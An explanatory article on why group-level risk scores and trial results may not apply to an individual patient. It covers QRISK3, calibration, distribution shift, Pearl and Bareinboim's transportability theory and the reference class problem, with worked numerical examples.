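# Detecting when a model's population-level knowledge fails to apply to an individual case

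## From a group average to one person

Population-level knowledge is knowledge of how often something happens in a group, such as how many patients survive an operation or which drug helps most people with a given complaint. Researchers gain it by studying one group, the source population. A doctor, a statistical formula or a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) then applies it to a second group, the target population, nearly always one member at a time. Applying group knowledge to one person works often enough that modern medicine depends on it, but it fails for some people, and it is hard to tell in advance who they are.

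Suppose a 58-year-old man in England has never had a heart attack or a stroke. His doctor enters his age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking habits and medical history into QRISK3, which gives him an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease, mainly heart attack and stroke, within ten years. QRISK3 is a risk score, a formula that turns a patient's characteristics into a predicted risk or a rank. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, recommends that doctors offer a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to patients whose risk is 10% or more. The man is just above that threshold, and he may fairly ask what the 11% means for him.

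The safest way to explain an 11% risk of heart attack or stroke is to describe a group of people. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe asking the patient to picture 100 people with the same characteristics. About 11 will have a heart attack or stroke and 89 will not, and nobody knows which group the patient will be in. "The same characteristics" means the same entries in the formula; the 100 may differ in everything else. *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* is stricter about its own 11% example, arguing that the figure gives a frequency among people with the patient's risk factors and does not estimate his own chance at all. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, finds group frequencies very useful in practice but sees no fully satisfactory way of turning them into a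 property of one person. Doctors still need a number to act on, so "individual risk" usually just means the probability that a model assigns to an outcome for one person. That number depends on which characteristics the model uses, a difficulty that philosophers call the reference class problem.

### Three ways the figure can mislead

The patient may come from a different population. British doctors used to rely on equations from Framingham, a town in Massachusetts whose residents researchers have followed since 1948. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) reports that a British version overestimated risk when tested on the records of 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. These were ordinary patients, but they lived in a different country and decades later than the Framingham residents behind the equations.

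Or the patient may belong to a subgroup that a correct average describes poorly. In *Use of large-scale HRQoL datasets to generate individualised predictions*, a study of hip replacement, the average patient had an 81% chance of improving. The researchers then sorted the patients into 55 groups, and only two groups had a chance within five points of 81%. Twelve groups, with 52,850 patients, were below 70%, and thirteen were at 95% or more. QRISK3 has a smaller version of this problem. The data behind its entry for severe mental illness included many people with moderate or severe depression. NICE's committee thought that these people had less extra cardiovascular risk than people with schizophrenia, so the score may be too low if the 58-year-old man has schizophrenia.

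Finally, the patient may have a decisive feature that the formula leaves out. NICE wants doctors to treat people with familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited disorder of very high cholesterol, as high-risk whatever their calculator score. It also warns that all the usual tools may underestimate risk in people who take HIV treatment or have recently stopped smoking. Such a patient is an exception, a case to which a generally sound rule does not apply because of some fact about it. When that fact is rare and decisive, psychologists call the exception a broken-leg case, after an example of Paul Meehl's.

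Whether something counts as a hidden subgroup or a missing feature can change. QRISK3 has inputs for migraine, lupus and steroid tablets, which QRISK2, the previous version, lacked. Statisticians can add a condition as an input once enough people with it appear in the records, but a very rare fact may never appear often enough.

### Bad luck and failed generalizations

Suppose the man takes no statin and has a heart attack at 60. This does not refute the 11% forecast, because 11 in every hundred men like him were expected to have one, and he may be one of them. A single outcome can contradict a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

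A long run of outcomes can test individual risk forecasts. In Dawid's test, *p*ᵢ is the risk forecast for person *i*, and *e*ᵢ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Over a long series of *n* people, the share who had the event, (*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ)/*n*, should come close to the average forecast, (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n*. The forecaster's own probabilities imply this long-run agreement, so a lasting gap discredits the forecasts. The series need not be enormous. If 100 people each have a 10% risk, independently of one another, the expected count is 10 with a standard deviation of 3, so 7 or 13 events would be unsurprising. With 1,000 people, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is about 9.5, so 150 events would be very hard to attribute to luck.

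Checking that predictions match outcomes on average across everyone is still a weak test, because it can miss errors within subgroups. Dawid imagines a place where it rains every other day and a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every evening. The forecasts match the long-run average exactly, but among every second day, it rains on all of them or none. The sign of a failed generalization is that the errors lean the same way among cases that have something in common. The investigator must choose the subset without looking at the outcomes, since otherwise one could group all the unlucky patients afterwards and call them a subgroup.

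One person's outcome is therefore poor evidence of whether the score was a good guide for them. A man with familial hypercholesterolaemia and a score of 11% may reach 68 in good health even though the score was a bad guide for him, as his doctor had reason to know from the start.

The evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould learned in July 1982, at 40, that he had abdominal mesothelioma, a rare cancer with a median survival of eight months after discovery. He lived until 2002. In *The Median Isn’t the Message*, a reprint of an older essay, Gould (2013) recalls his reasoning about that figure. Half of all patients outlive the median by definition. Survival times cannot fall below zero but can extend for years, so the upper half of the curve had to have a long tail. He was young, and his doctors had found the disease early, which put him in a subgroup with better prospects. He was also about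 to receive an experimental treatment, and he noted that a survival curve applies only to "a prescribed set of circumstances", in his case conventional treatment. Each of these points was a sound reason to doubt that eight months was the right figure for him. But we cannot tell from his survival whether the treatment, the early diagnosis or luck was the main reason he lived another twenty years.

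A risk score can be accurate even if many heart attacks occur in people with low scores. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Using Framingham, ASSIGN and QRISK2* reports that most cases arose in people whom the scores placed at low risk. This is expected when low-risk people are numerous. For example, 900 people at 5% risk would have about 45 cases, while 100 people at 20% risk would have about 20.

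The estimate itself is also uncertain, because a model built on few patients would have given different estimates if it had been built on a different sample. Riley and colleagues fitted the same type of model for death after a heart attack twice, once on 40,830 patients and once on 500. From the smaller sample, one person's estimated risk was 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. Such intervals are wider for people with rare combinations of characteristics, which makes them a partial warning sign. But they reflect only sampling variation, so a model built on hundreds of thousands of people from the wrong population can still have very narrow intervals.

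### How to measure a risk score

Researchers test a score by comparing its predictions with outcomes. Internal validation does this with people from the population the score came from, and external validation does it with people from another place or a later time. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that one successful external validation shows only how a score performed in one place at one time, and does not justify a general claim that it will work at other hospitals.

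The two most important properties of a risk model are discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people by risk. Its usual measure, the AUROC, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who has the outcome above a randomly chosen person who does not; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies in a group. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% should have the outcome.

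A score can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. In the British test of the Framingham equations, they ranked people about as well as QRISK2 did, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771. Yet QRISK2 would have put 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 above the 20% risk threshold then used for treatment, and the Framingham version 206. Calibration matters more than ranking to a man deciding whether to take a tablet for the rest of his life.

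A model that is well calibrated overall can be poorly calibrated for some subgroups. PREVENT is the American Heart Association's set of equations for predicting cardiovascular risk. Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, tested it on patients of a large Californian health system. Among all Asian adults, the basic equation predicted 1.18 times as many events as occurred. The ratio was 1.04 for Southeast Asian adults other than Vietnamese and 1.39 for Korean adults. A different study, *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations*, reports excellent calibration for nearly all such subgroups, but it used a narrower outcome and a different measure, the calibration slope, which shows whether high and low predictions are the right distance apart. A formula can have a good slope and still overestimate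 everyone's risk, so the two results do not really conflict.

For a yes-or-no test or alarm, patients care about the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that have the condition. It depends on both the test and how common the condition is. The table covers 1,000 people, 10% of whom have a coronavirus infection. The test detects 80% of infections (its sensitivity) and clears 98% of people without one (its specificity).

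| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| Negative test | 20 | 882 | 902 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 80 out of 98, or 81.6%. When only 5 people in 10,000 have the infection, the same test correctly identifies 4 of them but gives about 200 false positives, so the value drops to 2.0%. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, take both figures from Germany's public health institute. They also gave a coronavirus problem of this type to 30 physicians, and 28 got it wrong. The sample is small, but decades of earlier studies found similar results.

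### Two kinds of distribution shift

The coronavirus test was the same in both situations, but the people taking it were different. Statisticians call any difference between source and target data a distribution shift. The two kinds are a change in the mix of cases and a change in how outcomes depend on people's features.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains what a changed mix does. Suppose that a model predicts heart attacks over ten years from age and diabetes, and a diabetes clinic adopts it from general practice. The clinic sees far more people with diabetes, but a 60-year-old with diabetes may well have the same risk in either place. In symbols, P(X), the distribution of the features, has changed, while P(Y | X), the chance of the outcome given the features, has not. If the model was well calibrated for every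 kind of patient, it stays so. Its discrimination changes, since diabetes no longer separates one patient from another when everybody has it.

In diagnosis, by contrast, the disease causes the findings. A change in the patient mix then means that the disease has become more or less common, while P(X | Y), the chance of the findings given the disease, stays the same. Sensitivity, specificity and the AUROC therefore do not change, but the model is no longer well calibrated, as in the coronavirus example.

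Real data fit this account only roughly. When van Amsterdam reviewed 1,170 external validations of cardiovascular models, relative changes in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognosis as for diagnosis, though only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models and none had usable calibration figures. In the ovarian tumour study that Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe, 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour against 10% elsewhere, but discrimination did not stay constant, as every model ranked patients better at the cancer centres. Many diagnostic models combine causes of a disease, such as age, with its effects, so the theory applies to them only partly.

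The relation between features and outcome can also shift, as it did for EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The average prediction depends only on the patients' features, so its rise means that surgeons were operating on riskier patients, which is a change in the mix. Deaths fell anyway, so patients with the same features had become more likely to survive, probably because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. The model still ranked patients well throughout, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.85, so anyone who monitored only discrimination would have missed the problem.

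The 11% estimate for the man of 58 can still hold if he comes from a different population, provided that the populations differ only in their mix of characteristics and the formula includes every characteristic that differs. The estimate goes wrong when the relation between those characteristics and the outcome has changed, or when the populations differ in something the formula omits. These two problems look much the same from the outside. Causal researchers draw selection diagrams to mark where populations may differ.

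The two kinds also differ in how early anyone can notice them. A changed mix shows up in the inputs. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert rose from 9% to 21% within weeks of the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. The hospitals could see this change without waiting for outcomes, but they would have to know which patients really had sepsis to learn whether the alerts had become less trustworthy.

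### What a language model has learned

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across a large body of writing. Much medical writing describes typical cases, such as the usual course of a disease or the treatment that suits most patients. So when someone asks a model about a 58-year-old man with slightly raised cholesterol, the answer will tend to start from what is generally true of such men, and in that respect it resembles a population average.

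The resemblance is loose. QRISK3 has a fixed list of inputs and a documented source population, while a language model has neither. The medical writing a model learns from also covers exceptions, and a user can mention anything in a question, including the HIV treatment for which QRISK3 has no entry. But even a decisive fact included in the question may still change the model's answer too little.

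## When a finding can be carried to another population

To decide whether the 58-year-old man with an 11% risk should take a statin, his doctor also needs to know how much a statin would lower that risk. That estimate comes from randomized trials on other people, many of them in other countries. Doctors can test a risk score on local patients by waiting to see who falls ill, but a treatment effect is harder to check because patients who take a drug usually differ from those who don't. So the doctor needs some reason to think the trial result applies to local patients.

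Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out what justifies carrying a finding to another population. They complain that earlier writers mostly listed "threats", things that might go wrong when a result is applied elsewhere, and rarely stated the conditions under which applying it is justified. In their words, researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Pearl and Bareinboim instead show their assumptions in a diagram.

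### Causal graphs and do(x)

A causal graph is a drawing with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first may directly affect the second. A simple graph for statins has three variables: age, statin use and heart attack. Age affects who takes a statin, since doctors offer the drug more often to older people, and both age and statin use affect who has a heart attack. Each variable also has a function that determines its value from the variables with arrows into it and from background factors, written *U*, that the graph leaves out. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one. For example, leaving out an arrow from income to heart attack assumes that income makes no difference once age and statin use are held fixed.

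Medical records from such a population can mislead because people on statins are older, so they may have more heart attacks than people who don't take them, even if the drug works. The records give P(heart attack | statin), the share of statin users who have a heart attack. The doctor wants P(heart attack | do(statin)), the share of people who would have one if everybody took the drug. To compute it, one deletes the function that decides who takes statins, sets that variable to "yes" for everyone, and leaves the other functions alone. In the drawing, the arrow from age to statin disappears. A randomized trial also removes the effect of age on who gets the drug, by assigning it at random.

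Pearl's do-calculus consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x):

- Rule 1 lets one drop an observation that adds no information about the outcome.
- Rule 2 lets one replace an intervention with an observation when both have the same consequences for the outcome.
- Rule 3 lets one drop an intervention that cannot affect the outcome.

Each rule applies only if the graph implies a certain independence. Two variables are independent given what is known if every path between them is blocked. A path is blocked at a known variable if at least one of the path's arrows points away from that variable. A path is also blocked at a variable where two of the path's arrows meet, unless that variable or something it affects is known. Knowing such a variable can make its causes dependent. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but if you know that at least one came up tails,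 then seeing heads on the first means the second was tails.

### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim compare two populations using a causal graph that both populations share. They add a node *S* with an arrow into each variable whose function or background factors might differ between the populations, which produces a selection diagram. An *S* pointing at age means that the age mix may differ. If no *S* points at heart attack, the researcher assumes that the process leading to heart attacks is the same in both populations. In terms of distribution shift, an *S* on a feature usually represents a changed mix of cases, and an *S* on the outcome usually represents a changed relation between features and outcome.

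Let P be what researchers can observe in the source population, I the results of experiments there, and P∗ what they can observe in the target population, where they run no experiments. The effect P∗(y | do(x)) is transportable if and only if any two models that fit the selection diagram and give the same P, I and P∗ also give the same value for the effect.

The effect in the target population is written P(y | do(x), s), where *s* means "in the target population". Under the central theorem, this effect is transportable from the source population if the rules of do-calculus can turn the expression into one in which *s* appears only in terms without a "do". Researchers can estimate a term with *s* and no "do" by observing the target population. They can take a term with "do" and no *s* from the source trial, because it describes an experiment whose result is the same in both populations. A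 term with both would require an experiment in the target population, which nobody has.

### Los Angeles and New York

Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older. Age, *Z*, affects the outcome, and the only *S* in the diagram points at age. The derivation takes three lines:

P∗(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s)

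= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s) P(z | do(x), s)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P∗(z)

The second line splits the population by age. In the third, *s* drops out of the first term by Rule 1, because the city adds no information about the outcome once age is known. The intervention drops out of the second term by Rule 3, because a drug cannot change anyone's age. The result is an average of the effects at each age in the Los Angeles trial, weighted by New York's age distribution, which a census can provide.

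Suppose the treatment lowers the risk of a heart attack by 10 percentage points in the young and 2 points in the old. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are young, the average benefit there is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 points. If only 30% of New Yorkers are young, their average benefit is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points. Using the Los Angeles figure for New York would overstate the average benefit there by more than 70%. Both averages are too high for old patients as a group, whose average benefit is 2 points in either city. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) describes a smaller, real adjustment, in which a combination therapy raised two-year event-free survival by 13 points in a trial and by an estimated 10 points in a target group of early-stage patients.

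Reweighting of this kind is an old technique in demography, but it does not work for every variable that differs between two places, as the second example shows. Suppose neither study recorded age, but both recorded language skill, which tends to increase with age and has no effect of its own on the treatment or the outcome. The table gives invented numbers for Los Angeles and for two possible New Yorks. The treatment still benefits the young by 10 points and the old by 2.

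| Per 300 people | Los Angeles | New York, same ages | New York, older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, not fluent | 180 | 60 | 60 |
| Young, fluent | 30 | 150 | 10 |
| Old, fluent | 90 | 90 | 230 |
| Share fluent | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| True average benefit | 7.6 points | 7.6 points | 3.9 points |

In the Los Angeles trial, fluent people gain 4 points on average and the others gain 10. Reweighting these figures to New York, where 80% are fluent, gives 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 points. This is wrong whether New Yorkers learn languages earlier or are older. If they are the same age but learn languages earlier, the *S* that marks the difference between the cities in the causal diagram points at language skill. The correct transport formula is then P∗(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)), so the Los Angeles result applies without reweighting. If New Yorkers are older, *S* points at age, and the correct answer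 of 3.9 points cannot be calculated without data on age.

A survey of language skill would find 80% in both versions of the city. Pearl and Bareinboim make the stronger point that any pattern of treatment, outcome and skill that could arise when skill is only a stand-in for age could also arise when skill is itself a cause. So even unlimited data on those variables would not show which formula to use, and choosing one requires knowing why the cities differ.

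In the third example, the treatment affects the variable that differs. Say a drug lowers cholesterol, and this is part of how it prevents heart attacks, but New Yorkers' cholesterol responds less to it. The *S* points at cholesterol. Provided that no hidden factor affects both who takes the drug and their cholesterol, the transport formula is

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P∗(z | x)

The risk in each group, treated or untreated, is now weighted by the cholesterol levels of New Yorkers in that group, rather than of all New Yorkers. Suppose the Los Angeles trial finds these risks of a heart attack: 5% for treated people with low cholesterol, 15% for treated people with high cholesterol, and 10% and 20% for the corresponding untreated people. In Los Angeles, 80% of the treated and 20% of the untreated have low cholesterol, so the drug reduces the risk from 18% to 7%, a benefit of 11 points.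 In New York, only 50% of the treated have low cholesterol, while the untreated have the same levels as in Los Angeles. The drug therefore reduces the risk from 18% to 10%, a benefit of 8 points. The formula from the age example would use one set of weights for both groups. If half of New Yorkers take the drug, 35% of all New Yorkers have low cholesterol, and that formula gives a benefit of only 5 points.

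If a hidden factor does affect both drug-taking and cholesterol, New York's records no longer give the right weights. A second trial, run in New York, could supply them. It would only have to measure cholesterol, so it wouldn't need to wait for heart attacks.

### When no formula exists

Some diagrams rule out transport. In the smallest one, the treatment affects the outcome, a hidden factor affects both, and an *S* points at the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove that transport is impossible in this case by building two models that fit the same data.

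The proof can be illustrated with a hidden trait that half of all people carry. When people choose for themselves, carriers take the drug and non-carriers refuse it. In Los Angeles, people fall ill only when their treatment does not match their trait, so nobody who chooses for themselves falls ill, but half the people in each arm of a randomized trial do. In New York, everybody falls ill when people choose for themselves. This could be because the rule is reversed there and a match causes the illness, or because New Yorkers fall ill whatever they do. If everyone in New York had to take the drug, half would fall ill under the first explanation and all of them under the second. The Los Angeles records, the Los Angeles trial and the New York records are identical under both explanations, so a larger study of the same kind would not show which is right.

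Bareinboim and Pearl also give an algorithm that determines, for any selection diagram, whether an effect can be carried to the target population. It breaks the effect into pieces and tries to get each one from either the source experiments or observation of the target population. If it succeeds, it returns a transport formula. If it fails, it returns the part of the diagram responsible, which they call an s-hedge. An s-hedge is roughly a cluster of variables linked by hidden common causes. The cluster includes the treatment, leads to the outcome, and has an *S* pointing into it, though not necessarily at the outcome itself.

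Pearl and Bareinboim prove that an effect is transportable exactly when the diagram contains no s-hedge, and that do-calculus is complete for this purpose, meaning that its rules, with ordinary probability, can derive every transport formula that exists. If the algorithm finds no formula, none exists, and the researcher needs new data or stronger assumptions about, for example, how variables combine. The proofs allow for the worst case, in which any variable might change the effect of the treatment, and they accept that ruling out some of these interactions would make more effects transportable.

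### Assuming the graph, or assuming a stable effect

This certainty depends on first drawing a diagram that states where the populations differ, and a doctor who wonders whether a trial applies to local patients is often unsure of exactly that. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that selection diagrams require more knowledge than ordinary causal graphs, but argue that any serious attempt to draw causal conclusions from observational data needs similar judgements, and that a diagram at least lets other people see and dispute them. When some of the knowledge is unavailable, the theory can still show which missing facts matter.

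I think the better part of this reply is the last one.

A researcher relies on the same assumptions whether or not they are drawn in a diagram, and drawing them does not make them true. A cautious researcher could add an *S* wherever there is doubt. But with an *S* on every variable, the source trial becomes useless, and the researcher has to estimate the effect from the target population alone.

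Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, raise a more practical objection. To use a selection diagram, researchers must account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations, and for heart disease there are very many. Suppose a trial finds that homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. The target population probably differs in some unmeasured cause of heart disease, so the diagram does not justify concluding that homeopathy has no effect there either, although most people would conclude this without hesitation.

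Huitfeldt and colleagues consider a different assumption, that some measure of the effect stays the same across populations. One such measure is the risk ratio, the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it. Under this assumption, researchers have to account only for things that change the size of the effect. In the paper's example, codeine's side effects may differ between Norway and Japan because variants of CYP2D6, a gene involved in processing the drug, are more common in one country than in the other. If the risk ratio is the same for Norwegians and Japanese with the same variant, researchers need to adjust only for the variant, even if the countries differ in other ways.

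The weak point in carrying a trial's finding to another population is the choice of which measure of effect to treat as constant. Suppose a drug lowers a risk from 10% to 5% in a trial, and the risk without treatment in the target population is 40%. A constant risk ratio predicts a risk of 20% with treatment, while a constant risk difference predicts 35%. The trial result fits both assumptions equally well, so it can't be used to tell which prediction, if either, is right.

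Huitfeldt and colleagues offer a biological reason for choosing one effect measure over another. Among people who would fall ill without treatment, some share would still fall ill with it. This share will be the same in two populations if it depends on something equally common in both, such as a gene variant. If the treatment also never causes illness in people who would otherwise stay well, the share equals the risk ratio. For a treatment that only does harm, the same reasoning supports using the ratio of the chances of staying well. The argument fails for a treatment that helps some people and harms others.

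The two approaches are compatible because Pearl and Bareinboim allow for extra assumptions such as a stable risk ratio. Whether that assumption is safe is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. In *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials*, Shook-Sa, Zivich and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in which relative effects were more stable than absolute ones across people with different risks, but also a 2024 study in which relative effects often failed to carry over.

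Shook-Sa and colleagues applied the approach to tamoxifen, a drug for breast cancer. In 20 trials, the hazard ratio for death from the disease was 0.68, which means that the death rate at any given time was about a third lower with the drug. They applied this ratio to 22,726 women in England who had probably received such treatment, 18.3% of whom died of breast cancer within 15 years. If the assumption holds, treatment had lowered that risk by an estimated 7.3 percentage points. The estimated benefit was 4.4 points for women with tumours of up to 20 mm and 12.7 points for those with tumours over 50 mm.

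Hazard ratios are risky to carry to another population because the ratio for a whole population can change with the mix of high-risk and low-risk patients, even if the drug works equally well for everyone. In simulations with no variation in the drug's effect, the error in the estimated benefit was 0.5% when the other risk factors were moderate and 12.2% when they were strong. Everyone in the English group had taken the treatment, so the researchers could not check their result against untreated women. Instead, they varied the hazard ratio by 0.05 in each direction, which gave an overall benefit between 5.9 and 9.2 points. This range shows how sensitive the estimate is to the hazard ratio, but the researchers chose the 0.05, and the true error could be larger.

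### Checking the assumptions against data

Researchers can check whether the source population includes people like those in the target population. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* notes that the weights used to match a trial to its target population show this. If a few participants receive very large weights, each of them represents many patients in the target population. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) adds that a type of patient may be missing from the trial sample even if such patients had some chance of entering the trial.

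For a single patient, the easiest warning sign to use is that they would not have qualified for the study. The National Lung Screening Trial in the United States compared CT scans with chest X-rays in smokers and former smokers aged 55 to 74. Participants had to have smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years, and former smokers had to have quit within the past 15 years. A man who quit 20 years ago falls outside the trial, so any estimate for him based on it is an extrapolation.

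It is much harder to check whether participants and other patients with the same recorded characteristics would fare equally well under the same treatment. Both papers on extending trials conclude that data generally cannot confirm this. Data can sometimes refute it, though. In *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures*, Robertson, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied the lung screening trial's results to 951 people from a national health survey who met the trial's main entry criteria. CT screening was not yet readily available to these people, so their actual deaths showed the risk without it. The researchers adjusted the trial's X-ray group to match the survey on age, sex, race, education, smoking history, several illnesses and other characteristics. Even after this adjustment, the estimated risk of death within six years was about 7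 percentage points too low. An earlier trial had found that X-ray screening does not reduce deaths, so the X-rays cannot explain the gap. The trial's volunteers were evidently healthier in ways that the recorded characteristics did not capture.

Robertson and colleagues then assumed a stable risk ratio instead. They took the risk without CT screening from the survey and the ratio from the trial, and estimated that CT screening would lower the risk of death by 1.23 points. They cite the method's match with the survey's death rate as support, but it was bound to match because they took that rate from the survey. Nobody in the survey group received CT screening under the trial's plan, so the ratio remains untested. The study provides strong evidence against the first assumption but little evidence about the second.

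When two trials share a treatment, comparing its results across them offers another partial check. Ung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure*, combined two trials of drugs for psoriasis, a skin disease. One compared etanercept with ustekinumab, and the other compared ustekinumab with a placebo. They wanted to compare etanercept with the placebo, which no patient in the first trial had received. Because both trials gave ustekinumab, researchers can check whether similar patients did equally well on it. Before any adjustment, 70% of patients on the lower dose improved substantially in one trial and 67% in the other. On the higher dose, 75% and 68% did. Whether they assumed equal outcomes or equal effects, Ung and colleagues found that etanercept raised the chance of substantial improvement by about 50 percentage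 points, and an earlier trial had also found a large benefit. The check is indirect because patients who respond alike to ustekinumab might still respond differently to a placebo.

Variables that the treatment affects, as in the cholesterol example, have proved the hardest to handle in practice. In 2019 Huitfeldt and colleagues knew of no published case that argued convincingly for adjusting for one. *Transporting results from a trial to an external target population* (Ross, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) examines a realistic example, whether patients start their assigned medication. In a trial of two medications for opioid addiction, 72% of the patients assigned to naltrexone and 94% of those assigned to buprenorphine did so. In another trial the figures were 47% and 73%. Naltrexone is harder to start because patients must first go several days without opioids, and the first trial probably helped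 by paying participants for their time and giving them more contact with staff.

Ross and colleagues wanted to estimate the risk of relapse among patients admitted to ordinary treatment centres. Their formula weights the outcomes of patients who do and do not start the medication by how common each group would be in ordinary care. But the admission records do not show who started which medication, so the weights are unknown. The researchers therefore multiply the trial's starting rate by an assumed factor and repeat the calculation over a plausible range of values. Based on the other trial, the factor would be about 0.65 for naltrexone and 0.78 for buprenorphine. The diagram shows exactly which quantity is missing, but finding its value would require new data.

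Being in a trial can also change outcomes directly, for example through closer monitoring or extra advice. Chiu and Dahabreh (2026) show in *Comparing randomized trials* that two trials can therefore disagree even after researchers have adjusted correctly for every difference between their participants. The adjusted results agree only if these effects of taking part are absent, equal in both trials, or the same for treated and untreated participants. Researchers can test for agreement, but if the results differ, the test alone cannot show whether the cause was the patients or how the trials were run.

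### From a group's effect to one patient

Even a correct transport formula gives an effect only for a population or a stratum (everyone who shares certain recorded characteristics), not for one person. In the age example, old patients gain 2 points on average. The treatment might save 2 in every 100 of them and do nothing for the rest, or it might save 12 and harm 10. A trial cannot distinguish these cases, because it observes each participant only with the treatment or only without it.

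*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) distinguishes a model of a population, which requires the functions and the distribution of the background factors *U*, from a model of one individual, which requires that individual's own value of *U*. Transport formulas average over *U*, so the formula would be the same even though an old patient with an unusual value of *U* might gain far more than 2 points or be harmed.

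Recording more characteristics narrows the gap only for those characteristics. A codeine trial that did not test for CYP2D6 variants cannot provide a separate figure for people with a rare variant, even when a doctor knows that a patient has it. Each new characteristic also puts the patient in another group. In the English breast cancer data, a woman with a small tumour and five affected lymph nodes belongs to two groups that gained different amounts from treatment: 4.4 points for women with small tumours and 12.4 for women with cancer in four to nine nodes.

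## Which group's frequency applies to one person

Neither group's figure is obviously the right one for the woman with a small tumour and five affected lymph nodes. This is the reference class problem. A reference class is a group whose observed frequency serves as the probability for one of its members. The problem arises because everybody belongs to many groups with different frequencies.

The English logician John Venn described the problem of choosing which group's frequency applies to one person in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces the passage from the 1876 edition. Venn begins with the known frequency that eight out of ten men aged fifty live eleven more years. This gives us some idea of whether John Smith, who is fifty, will reach 61. Venn then supposes that we start with Smith and have to find the right group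 for him. Smith is a man of fifty, but he may also be a smoker or have tuberculosis, and each of these groups has its own death rate.

Courts also have to decide which group's frequency applies to one person. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes the case of Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian toll collector living in New Jersey. Officers at John F. Kennedy Airport caught him with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. He had possibly made eight such trips, and the court needed an estimate of the total amount of heroin for sentencing. The government's statistician based an estimate on all the Nigerian smugglers caught at that airport between Shonubi's first and last known trips. But Shonubi also belonged to other groups that could give different estimates, such as smugglers living in New Jersey, or toll collectors, most of whom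 carry no heroin.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the problem, proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) illustrates this with Eric, a patient with jaundice. If 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis and the doctor knows nothing else about Eric, the probability that he has hepatitis is 80%. If the doctor also has good figures for jaundiced patients of Eric's age, those figures are better because they use more of what the doctor knows.

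But the class cannot keep getting narrower. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) imagine an insurer estimating the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. If the reference class includes only people identical to Alice, it is empty. The insurer has to include people who differ from her in some respects, and there are many ways to choose which respects to ignore. Training a statistical model on the insurer's records does not avoid this choice because, in Roth and Tolbert's view, the model only forms such groups automatically.

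The table uses invented numbers to show what John Smith would gain and lose from a narrower class. The last column gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with each sample.

| Men aged 50 in the records | Number | Alive at 61 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80% | 79–81% |
| With tuberculosis | 400 | 200 | 50% | 45–55% |
| With tuberculosis, from Smith's town | 25 | 10 | 40% | 21–61% |
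| With tuberculosis, from Smith's town, in his trade | 2 | 2 | 100% | 16–100% |

If Smith has tuberculosis, the second row is better for him than the first, because the rates differ by 30 points and chance cannot explain that. The third row may not be better than the second, because a sample of 25 men typically misses the true rate by about 10 points. The second row's 50% will usually be the better estimate even for men from Smith's town, unless the town's true rate differs from it by 10 points or more. Measuring that difference well would require records of more men from the town. The men in the last row resemble Smith most, but there are only two of them, so the row is nearly useless for predicting how long he will live.

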